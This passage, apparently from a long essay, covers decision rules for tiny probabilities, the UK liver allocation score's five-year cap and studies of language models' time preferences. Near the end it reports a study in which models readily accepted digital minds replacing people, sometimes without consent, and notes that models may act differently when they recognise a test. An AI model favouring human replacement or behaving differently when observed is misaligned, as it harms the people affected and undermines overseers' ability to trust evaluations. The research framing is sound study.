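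Now suppose historians could find out the true total, as in Wilkinson's example of research into the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation. Whatever figure they found, an authority that rejects fanaticism and ignores known facts about the past would no longer prefer C. It must therefore choose C today while knowing that any possible discovery would change its mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

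This happens only if the uncertainty is extremely wide, but Wilkinson cites an argument by Christian Tarsney that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably for gambles with much smaller chances. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in their full generality.

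### What fanatics must accept

Fanatics run into the same inconsistency. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains a result by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell about the St Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the prize is 2^n happy lives. The expected number of lives is infinite, because each possible value of n adds one life to the sum. A fanatic therefore prefers the game to any fixed number of lives.

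An improved game that pays one extra life in every case is clearly better than the original. But a fanatic knows before playing that, whatever finite result the improved game gives, they would want to exchange it for a new turn at the original. This is the kind of inconsistency that Wilkinson found absurd in the Indus Valley case.

Kosonen shows how a fanatic could lose money this way. The fanatic owns a turn at the improved game and expects that, once the result is known, someone will offer to swap it for a turn at the original game if the fanatic pays $100. Knowing that they would accept, they pay $50 now to prevent the offer, although they could have kept the improved game for nothing by refusing later.

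Beckstead and Thomas also argue that if infinite value is possible, a reckless agent will prefer any chance of it to any finite good. They imagine a future society that can build a utopia or study ways to create infinite value. If its members were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, and that seems right. Wilkinson shows that every alternative to fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but he doesn't show that the drawbacks of fanaticism are less serious.

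### Bounded utility

Utility is the number whose expected value a decision-maker maximises, and it is bounded if no outcome, however good, can exceed some limit. Suppose a system gives a gain of x QALYs a utility of

10^12 × (1 − e^(−x/10^12))

For small gains, the bounded value is almost equal to x, so option A is worth about 100. Option C's prize can't be worth more than 10^12, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning it is worth at most 1, and the system chooses A. Kosonen notes that standard axioms for expected utility already require a bound, which makes bounding value the orthodox solution in decision theory.

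A bound leads to extreme caution once the stakes are near it. The same system would choose 10^13 QALYs for certain over a 99.99% chance of 10^20, giving up a near-certain gain ten million times as large to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure.

Bounding utility can also encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its glorious past was fabricated. One policy would help everyone if the past was as good as it seems, and another would help a few people if it wasn't. If the past was that good, utility is already so close to its upper limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. A system with bounded utility might therefore choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

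Bounds on bad outcomes are harder to defend, because each person's suffering doesn't seem to matter less when more people suffer. If a system's lower bound were close to the loss from a billion deaths, the system would barely try to prevent a billion more deaths.

Bounding value may also not be enough if the system is uncertain which moral theory is right. Suppose it gives 99% weight to a theory with bounded value and 1% to one without a bound, and takes the weighted average of their scores in the same units. The unbounded theory alone contributes 1% of 10^8, or a million, to C's score, far more than A's total of 100. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result for anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. A moral parliament with fixed seats could avoid this result.

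### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignored. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably vary between people. Buffon and Condorcet would both reject option C. Option C would still count under Monton's threshold, since its chance of success is 2,000 times the threshold.

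Monton argues that gains average out only over many gambles, and one person's life is too short for that. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but not for moral choices, because many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes.

A system that ignores probabilities below a threshold can still choose long shots just above it. With a threshold of one in a million, it would sacrifice any guaranteed benefit for a 1 in 999,999 chance of a large enough prize, but ignore a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of the same prize.

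The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten more years of life" may have a 50% chance, but each specific way of spending those years has a minute one. A system that treated each way as a separate outcome might ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore discuss ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, such as the best and worst millionth, except to break ties. This gives the same result however finely the outcomes are described, but it has bizarre implications near the threshold. For example, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold can't outweigh a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

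### Splitting one risk into many

A probability threshold also fails when a large risk consists of many small ones. Suppose a farm chemical would yield 100 QALYs but has a 2% chance of contaminating the drinking water, which would lose 10,000 QALYs. A ministry's AI system, which ignores probabilities below one in a million, recommends refusing the permit. The manufacturer then applies for 100,000 separate permits, one for each field, with independent risks. Each field's risk is about one in five million, so the system ignores it and recommends approving every permit, though the combined risk is still about 2%.

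| | One application | 100,000 permits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 QALYs | 0.001 each, 100 in total |
| Chance of contamination | 2% | 1 in 5 million each, 1.98% in total |
| Expected loss that the system counts | 200 QALYs | 0 |
| True expected loss | 200 QALYs | 198 QALYs |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Approve every permit |

A likely harm can be split into negligible risks without anyone trying to cheat. Kosonen describes people firing guns into the air at a celebration. Each person in the crowd has a negligible chance of being hit, but a bullet will probably hit someone.

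In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence stations could each try to stop it at a small cost. With ten million stations, each having an independent 1-in-2-million chance of success, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will succeed if they all try. But if each station ignores chances below one in a million, none will try.

As a remedy, Kosonen considers applying the threshold to what a whole group of decision-makers can achieve together. The ministry would then judge the policy of approving such permits, which has a 1.98% chance of causing contamination, and every station would fire at the asteroid.

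This approach violates separability. A lone station with a 1-in-2-million chance of success would do nothing, but an identical station would fire if ten million others existed, even though its own cost and chance of success were the same. Timid views also violate separability in Wilkinson's Egyptian example.

Someone must also decide which decisions belong to the same policy. If the ministry groups permits by applicant, the manufacturer can avoid the grouping by setting up 100,000 subsidiaries. Grouping permits by the harm they could cause, such as contaminating one water supply, would prevent this. A very broad grouping would bring option C back, since a trillion independent programmes like it would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But a million muggers who all claim powers from the same Seventh Dimension are hardly more likely to pay than one, because their claims are not independent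 and are probably all true or all false.

Whether a threshold applies to each donor or to all donors together also matters for longtermism, whose case can rest on tiny chances of affecting the far future. On the estimates Kosonen uses, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion if spent on AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if spent on asteroid detection. Under Monton's threshold, a donor would ignore only the last of these. Under Buffon's, they would ignore all three, unless they judged the effect of all donors together. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. That conclusion is more convincing for society as a whole than for a single donor, because the donor's case depends on applying the threshold to the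 whole group.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's rule for attitudes to risk, which supports some kinds of precaution, also gives long shots less weight. If the rule squares the probability of the better outcome, C's one chance in a trillion gets a weight of 10^−24, and C is worth only 0.0001 QALYs. But a prize above 10^26 QALYs would beat option A again. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any such weighting still permits fanaticism, because a large enough prize will win as long as the weight stays above zero and utility has no limit. If the weight falls to zero at some small probability, the rule becomes a threshold and has the same problems.

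Risk weighting can also change which outcome a cautious system pursues. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that sufficient risk aversion can turn the longtermist case for preventing extinction into a case for hastening it, because a long future might contain vast suffering. Suppose humanity's survival has a 60% chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of producing one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of 20. If the rule squares the 60% chance to get a weight of 0.36, survival is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28, and the system would rank extinction above survival. A designer who adopted risk weighting only to stop a system from pursuing long shots might not expect that result.

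### Systems that make millions of decisions

A risk that one official can reasonably ignore may be almost certain to occur at least once when an AI system makes the same decision millions of times. The table gives the chance of at least one such event, assuming the decisions are independent.

| Chance per decision | 1 million decisions | 1 billion decisions | 1 trillion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
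| 1 in a million | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

A system that checks ten million prescriptions a day should therefore count a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, because errors at that rate will cause about ten deaths a day. This doesn't require fanaticism, since the average result over so many decisions will be close to the expected value. Monton's point about the shortness of one life doesn't apply for the same reason.

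Repetition doesn't justify option C in the same way. A system that chose C over A a million times a day for a century would give up about 3.7 trillion QALYs and have only a 3.6% chance of succeeding even once. Designers can therefore use ordinary expected value for frequent small risks without settling whether a system should ever choose C.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If every copy of a system has the same flaw, there may be a one-in-a-million chance that all ten million prescriptions are wrong on the same day. The expected number of errors is the same, but the likely pattern is a long period with no errors and then a disaster. A good record over the first few years would therefore be weak evidence about the risk.

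Scale makes Pascal's mugging more dangerous too. A person meets few muggers, but anyone who found a claim that worked on one copy of an AI system could send it to every copy. The cost of paying a mugger therefore includes what the system will lose to everyone who hears that it pays. This gives even a system that maximises expected value a reason to ignore, as a general policy, enormous promises that nobody can check. The policy gives it no reason to reject option C, because the odds of that option are known.

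## A deployed case: the five-year horizon in UK liver allocation

The health authority and its programmes are invented, but the UK already uses a formula that weighs near-term survival against later survival. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adult on the national waiting list is offered a donated liver first. The score counts the next five years of a patient's life in full and ignores everything after that.

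### How the score ranks patients

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients mainly by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). The new scheme compares patients across all seven UK centres. When a liver becomes available, a computer makes two predictions for every compatible patient: how long they would survive over the next five years with that liver, and how long without a transplant. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, defines the score as the first prediction minus the second. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

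The score is a number of days. Each prediction is a curve that gives the patient's chance of being alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, so

score = expected days alive within five years with the liver − expected days alive within five years without it

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the score to patients as the difference in their chances of being alive in five years. That is close, but the score counts days lived, and a death in the first year loses far more of them than a death in the fifth.

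The predictions come from conventional regression models that use 28 facts about the donor and the patient, including the patient's age. The score isn't used for every liver. If a donor died after the heart stopped, rather than from a brain injury, doctors at a nearby centre choose the recipient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, UK surgeons transplanted 6,623 livers from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and about 2,400 of them went to patients selected by score.

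In a hypothetical case, a transplant would give a 30-year-old 1.0 extra year of life within the next five years and 25 extra years over a lifetime. It would give a 65-year-old 2.2 extra years within five years and 9 over a lifetime. The younger patient scores about 365 and the older one about 800, so the older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 16 more years from it. The 30-year-old scores lower because someone that age can often survive several years without a transplant, so most of the benefit comes after the five years the score covers.

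### How a cap differs from a discount rate

At NICE's standard discount rate of 3.5%, a year of life 6 years from now has a weight of 0.81 and one 20 years from now has 0.50. Under the five-year cap, both have a weight of zero. A large enough later benefit can outweigh a discount, but no benefit after the fifth year can raise a patient's score under the cap.

The table applies both methods to the invented pair, on the assumption that each patient's gain in the first five years is spread evenly over those years, and the rest evenly from then until year 45 for the younger patient and year 20 for the older one.

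| Method | Years gained, 30-year-old | Years gained, 65-year-old | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cap | 1.0 | 2.2 | 65-year-old |
| Ten-year cap | 4.0 | 4.5 | 65-year-old |
| No cap, 10% discount rate | 4.6 | 4.0 | 30-year-old |
| No cap, 3.5% discount rate | 11.9 | 6.5 | 30-year-old |
| No cap, no discounting | 25 | 9 | 30-year-old |

Without the cap, the older of these two patients would come first only at discount rates above about 13.5%, which no health body would defend in public. The five-year cap also puts the older patient first, and a ten-year cap would too.

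According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83% of adults who have a planned first liver transplant are still alive five years later. A five-year cap underestimates how long these patients live because it leaves out any survival beyond that point.

### Why five years?

The designers said they chose five years because five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not (quoted in Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The first version of the score used transplants from 2006 to 2012, and the statisticians took the records from the national registry in July 2014. By then, the most recent patients had only about 18 months of follow-up.

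That worry about confidence in the estimates was reasonable, but a cap excludes years based on how far away they are. It removes year six for every patient, however well doctors can predict it, and keeps some poor estimates from earlier years. Most people on the waiting list receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so there is little direct evidence about survival without a transplant after that. The sickest patients also tended to get livers first and so dropped out of the waiting-list data. The statisticians tried to correct for this, since it would otherwise make waiting look safer than it is.

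When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in 2021, it filled the gap with survival curves from published studies and other registries. By then its earliest transplant patients had 15 years of follow-up. It kept the five-year cap, although it could have used those records and outside evidence to estimate survival beyond year five.

### What patients and researchers found

The scheme began in 2018 with a five-year limit, although a patient group had warned in 2015 that this would underestimate the years of life younger patients stood to gain. In its official feedback, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group also said that a younger person who dies loses more expected years, and that a long wait can damage someone's career and chances of having a family.

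In November 2023, the *Financial Times* published an investigation focused on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out how the score treated her age from an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

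In 2024, researchers measured the effect of age using records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The unit had assessed 2,093 people with chronic liver disease since 2002, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data, calculated everyone's score, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures. The table gives the median score for each group.

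| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD, the UK measure) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for both groups, because it can't exceed five years and most recipients live that long. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers promoted it over the old system because it would also account for survival after the operation.

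The gap between the two median scores is 611 days, or about 1.7 years. Younger patients benefit more overall if their gain after year five exceeds the older patients' by more than that. This seems very likely for people 20 or 30 years younger, though the researchers didn't estimate it.

The researchers found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even when their disease was too mild to meet the UKELD of 49 required to join the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, a sign of very urgent disease, to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems didn't give priority by age. These findings come from modelled scores for one unit's patients, and the researchers warn that the waiting-list data behind the score may be biased, so the findings don't show how many younger people died because of the scoring system.

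Trivedi's claim is probably too strong as a general rule. In NHS Blood and Transplant's simulation of the revised score, 38% of the patients aged 17 to 39 on the list received a liver, compared with 63% of those in their sixties.

### The case for the score

NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the scheme to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The Edinburgh researchers are critical of the score, but they accept that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018 and that death rates became more equal across age groups. Older patients had been more likely to die waiting, so giving them more livers evened out the risk. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait could see the shift towards older patients as a success.

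Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the list for a planned transplant died or became too ill for one within a year of joining. Since it began, the figure has varied from year to year between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Sharing also moved from regional to national at the same time, so the score's share of any improvement can't be determined from these figures. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain the improvement.

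Defenders can also argue that short-run predictions are more reliable. The British Liver Trust tells patients that doctors find it hard to predict how long anyone will live after a transplant, and that benefit is the hardest goal to check. Whether a 30-year-old lives the predicted 25 years depends on whether the new liver lasts, whether the disease returns and how medicine changes. Nobody can check that prediction for decades, while a five-year prediction made in 2018 could be checked in 2023.

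This is a good reason to give the later years less weight, but it doesn't justify giving them none. If the allocation body counted each year after the fifth at 10% of its value, the invented 30-year-old would gain 3.4 weighted years and the 65-year-old about 2.9, so the younger patient would come first. The older patient would come first only if later years counted for less than about 7% of their value.

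A reader who commented on Narayanan and colleagues' essay defended the score differently, pointing out that the earlier formula was also statistical and that any system that rations livers needs some rule. That is true, but the patients objected to the horizon in this rule.

### The 2022 revision for cancer patients

The first version of the score also worked badly for people with liver cancer. It used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. As a result, it predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

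To correct this, NHS Blood and Transplant ran 14 simulations of a year's allocation, with 1,194 patients and 559 donors. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, but in a simulation of the existing score they came first for 5% of the livers. Under the version the working group recommended, they came first for 15%. The estimated number of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant barely changed, falling from 49 to 48.

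The simulations also showed that a minor technical setting could change the results substantially. The models allowed survival to vary with the year a patient joined the list, so the statisticians had to choose which past year to use for new patients. With the same updated data, cancer patients came first for 3% of livers if the models used the earliest year and for 21% if they used the latest.

The recommended version did worse on the body's own measure, as the estimated total of patient-years fell from 4,086 to 3,886. It also moved livers towards older patients, since people with liver cancer tend to be older. The table compares what happened in 2018–19 with the simulation.

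| Age | Share who received a liver, 2018–19 | Share in the simulation of the revised score |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

The working group reported that treating cancer patients more fairly caused this shift, and accepted it. So the officials weighed one group's claims against another's, and gave up some patient-years to do it. But their measure of patient-years seems to have stopped at five years, like the score, since it comes to less than three and a half years per patient. If so, they couldn't see from it what younger patients were losing after year five.

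The revised score came into use in October 2022. The following May, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer.

### What has changed since 2024

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme. In April 2025, seven patient groups sent the organisation a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but argued that there was now enough data to give more weight to life beyond five years. They also asked the review to consider quality of life, since the score counts a day of severe illness the same as a day of good health. One patient who had waited more than three years described being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

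That September, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, described the review's draft recommendations. The draft proposed replacing the benefit score with a simpler one that measures need. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor, and patients with certain diagnoses would receive extra points. Patients would be able to appeal and to see how their priority was calculated. PSC Support complained that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

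The review is finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named the people who would lead putting it into practice. The score appears to have changed little. In its October 2025 monitoring report, NHS Blood and Transplant listed no revision after May 2023, and in July 2026 its website still presented the benefit score as the way it matches livers to patients.

A score based on need would probably remove much of the disadvantage to younger patients, because equally ill patients would have similar priority whatever their age. But it still wouldn't count the years that the cap leaves out. If the invented 30-year-old and 65-year-old were equally ill, they would have equal priority, even though the younger would gain 25 years and the older 9. A health service may have good reasons to choose such a score, including a belief that an older person's life deserves the same protection.

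The five-year horizon was first chosen because of the length of the available records. The designers needed an outcome that their models could predict, so they used five-year survival as a stand-in for the benefit of a transplant. This also determined how much a young patient's later life would count, and there is no sign that anyone debated it as a question of fairness between present and future years. Narayanan and colleagues note that public explanations of the score list its inputs, such as age and blood results, but give much less detail about the outcome it predicts. A patient who read that list would have learned that age affects the score, but not that the score leaves out survival beyond five years.

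## What time preferences language models show

The liver score's five-year horizon is in its published formula, but researchers have to infer a language model's time preference from its choices. On one standard questionnaire, models appear several times more patient than people. That result may be unreliable, because in other tests some models change their answer when the same two options are reordered.

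### From choices to a number

Psychologists often measure patience with the Kirby questionnaire, which offers 27 choices such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The delays range from a week to about six months. Under hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kt, a smaller sum S today and a larger sum L in D days are equally attractive when

k = (L/S − 1) / D

The choice between $54 and $55 corresponds to a k of 0.00016 per day, and the choice between $31 today and $85 in a week corresponds to 0.25. Anyone who waits for the $55 should therefore have a k below 0.00016, and anyone who takes the $31 should have one above 0.25. A person's score is the k consistent with the most answers.

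Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use forced choices more broadly, to compare outcomes as different as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They show the model each pair in both orders and count its answers. They then give each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x), with standard deviation σ(x), and look for the values that best predict the counts under the formula

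P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers 23 models and 500 outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In choices involving delayed rewards, GPT-4o, now an old model, discounted hyperbolically, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. People's answers often look hyperbolic too, so larger models may be reproducing the human pattern in their training text more faithfully, though the fit alone can't show that.

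Fitting a curve to a model's answers gives an estimate of its time preferences even when the answers make little sense. *Sparks of Rationality* found that most models it tested did not reliably choose the later sum more often as the premium for waiting grew. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven leading models on trade-offs specific to AI systems and found coherent preferences in only 8.3% of 48 combinations of model and trade-off type. These results are compatible with the orderly rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because a model might rank very different outcomes consistently yet answer erratically when only the size of a payment or the length of a delay changes.

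### Are models more patient than people?

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave the Kirby questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table compares their scores with published figures for people. The last column applies each k to a payment due in a year.

| Respondent | k per day | Answers that fit this k | Value today of $100 in a year |
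|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | $52 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 96% | $17 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | $10 |

The models seem patient compared with the human controls, who answered the same questions and whose k is five to eight times as high, but they still discount steeply. Claude's k of 0.0016 is per day, not per year. It reduces the value of a payment by 37% in the first year, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 58%. The Treasury's new headline rate is 3%.

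Extended to 50 years, these curves would value option B, the medical research programme with a 1% chance of success, at about 331 QALYs with Claude's k and 42 with the human controls' k. Option A is worth 100 QALYs, so the choice of k could determine which option ranks higher. However, 50 years is about a hundred times the longest delay in the questionnaire, so neither figure measures how Claude or anyone else would choose.

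A second method gave much higher discount rates. The researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between the two. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score. Its mean k was higher, at 0.076, because a few answers implied extreme impatience. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight questions, with a median k of 0.057 for those. By this method both models look less patient than the human controls, but nobody measured the controls' switching points this way, so the comparison isn't fair.

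Asking the models to reason before answering didn't reliably help. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only ten questions when it reasoned first. It once chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week, giving inflation as a reason. When the researchers told it to answer as a heroin patient, its reasoning favored taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but its final answer changed from "now" to "later" at $925. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had that day, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

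These failures come from small models, and the researchers did not run the search on Claude or Gemini. The failures still show that a model can produce a tidy questionnaire score without having a stable preference.

### Choosing under a deadline

In another experiment, the same researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Most prompts set a time horizon and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within it. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so it was the right answer at every discount rate. These prompts therefore test whether a model can apply a horizon rather than how patient it is.

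Each model answered 960 prompts, covering ten settings for the horizon (including none), three sizes for the later payment, four formats and eight ways of describing the situation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the version of Qwen that the paper studies most closely, failed: with horizons of one to five years, it chose the payment that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. These rates are close to chance because the model nearly always chose whichever option was listed first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases.

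The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The paper argues that the Claude models succeed by following a crude rule, choosing the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years, rather than by working out which payment can arrive in time. But the larger payment arrives at ten years, so both methods would produce the same choices. A better test would move that payment to year four and check whether a model with a five-year horizon switched to it. The paper has stronger evidence against two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At horizons of 20 and 50 years, their answers began to depend on the order of the options, while Claude Opus 4.7's stayed stable.

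The prompts without a horizon come closer to measuring time preference. The table shows how often five models chose the payment in ten years.

| Model | Earlier payment listed first | Later payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

Sonnet usually chose whichever option was listed second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the later payment 55% of the time, which could be mistaken for a slight preference for the future. Mazeika and colleagues' method would count these answers as near-indifference, which is a sensible way to rank outcomes. But an official who asks for advice sees the options in only one order, and could get a confident recommendation that depends on that order.

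Even the stable answers only loosely constrain the discount rate. Someone who prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months has a rate below about 18% a year. If the later payment is $500,000, the limit is about 40%. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 81% of the time when it was $100,000, and every time when it was larger. These choices are consistent with a rate of 1% or 15%, so they don't show whether the rate is above or below 9.65%, where the choice between A and B changes.

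The two tests also suggest that a curve fitted over months may not hold over years. With Claude's k from the questionnaire, the $20,000 would be worth about $15,500 today and the $100,000 about $14,600. The curve therefore predicts a slight preference for the earlier payment, but Opus usually chose the later one. The questionnaire may have used a different Claude model, so the two results may not conflict.

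Most models were better at respecting the time horizon when asked to choose on behalf of a committee, and most were worse when the decision was presented as a personal choice. So a developer who tests a model on household budgets can't assume it will behave the same way when advising a ministry.

### Steering the preference from inside

The researchers also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choice. In one case they used two prompts that differed only in a sentence setting an eight-month horizon. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt included that sentence and $500,000 in ten years when it didn't. They then copied the model's internal activity from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see which copies reversed the choice.

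In this and many similar pairs, the layers that mattered most were in the upper half of the network. Activity there ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries, but the model's choices at one to five years depended mainly on which option came first, so the model held more information about time than it used. Just before the reply began, a simple division between "sooner" and "later" replaced this graded information.

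The researchers changed the preference with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. To get the pattern, they took the difference between the model's activity on long-term answers and on immediate ones, and averaged it across 300 pairs. Adding the pattern shifted the model towards long-term answers, and subtracting it shifted the model towards immediate ones. At the best setting, the odds of the long-term answer over the immediate one rose by a factor of about 3.4.

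The 3.4 figure describes a change in the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, not in how often it chose the long-term one. The researchers took the average log-probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment of the long-term answer, and subtracted the same average for the immediate answer. Over 20 test prompts, steering raised this difference from 0.17 to 1.39, and e^(1.39 − 0.17) is about 3.4. The difference was positive before steering, so the model already leaned towards long-term answers on average. There was also little room to steer harder, since the best result came at a strength of 50 and the quality of the model's writing declined at 60.

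It is also unclear whether the pattern represents time preference. The researchers took it from pairs that never mention time, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" against "culture-building and capability development", so that it wouldn't merely pick up words like "years". But it may have captured a preference for strategy over urgent repairs. When the model wrote freely, steering shifted its language from triage towards strategy. A hospital's system could talk more about strategy without giving any more weight to a patient's life in 2076, and nobody has shown how to convert steering strength into a discount rate.

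### Money is a poor stand-in for welfare

Interest complicates choices about money. Waiting 117 days to turn $54 into $55 gives a return of about 5.9% a year. Anyone who can safely earn more than that should take the $54, even if they care equally about this year and next. A model that has learned this from finance textbooks will choose the same way, whatever weight it would give to future patients. This reasoning doesn't carry over to choices about welfare, because a QALY can't be invested to earn interest.

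The payments in these tests also go to the same recipient whether they come sooner or later, whereas in the choice between A and B, treating today's patients means leaving different people untreated in 50 years. It is also unclear whose preference a model reports when offered $54, since it has no use for the money. It may be imitating a typical person or giving the advice it would give a customer, and assigning it a role such as "heroin patient" can change the result. The experiment with models as trustees did cover welfare, but only the individual voter's and only over 30 years.

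### What models say about the far future

Models have answered direct questions about their priorities in a few informal tests. One test, in May 2026, covered seven leading models, some at several settings, for a total of ten versions. Eight of the ten put global health first when asked where they would give money, and none put risks from AI first. When asked which jobs are morally best, seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second. The models' answers about giving put near-term welfare first, but their answers about jobs look closer to the views of the longtermists who favour spending on AI safety.

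Neither answer reveals a discount rate. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people alive today, so a model might rank work on preventing one highly while giving no weight to anyone born after 2100. Asking "what would you do with it" instead of "where would you give it" moved the answers away from the causes that effective altruists favour. Gemini's answers included almost none of those causes when the message came from a parent who wanted to help after taking a child to hospital.

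In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about larger decisions, such as how to run a leading AI company and whether to accept a future with few biological humans. The models accepted digital minds replacing people fairly readily, in some cases even when the people had not agreed to it. They generally accepted humans handing over decisions to AI systems if the gain in welfare was large enough, though the gain required differed between models. They mostly refused bargains with AI systems that had escaped control.

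These answers are relevant to Hendrycks's warning about total utilitarianism, which relied mainly on evidence about people who work at AI companies. A model that accepts replacing humanity in return for more welfare is reasoning much as a total utilitarian would. But the evidence is thin. The evaluation took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run. Language models wrote its code, and one helped word the questions. Gundlach calls it exploratory and hopes to test how robust the answers are. Its questions also concern how much welfare would justify a change, not how much less that welfare counts if it arrives in 500 years.

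### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, which would make its test answers weaker evidence of how it would act in real use.

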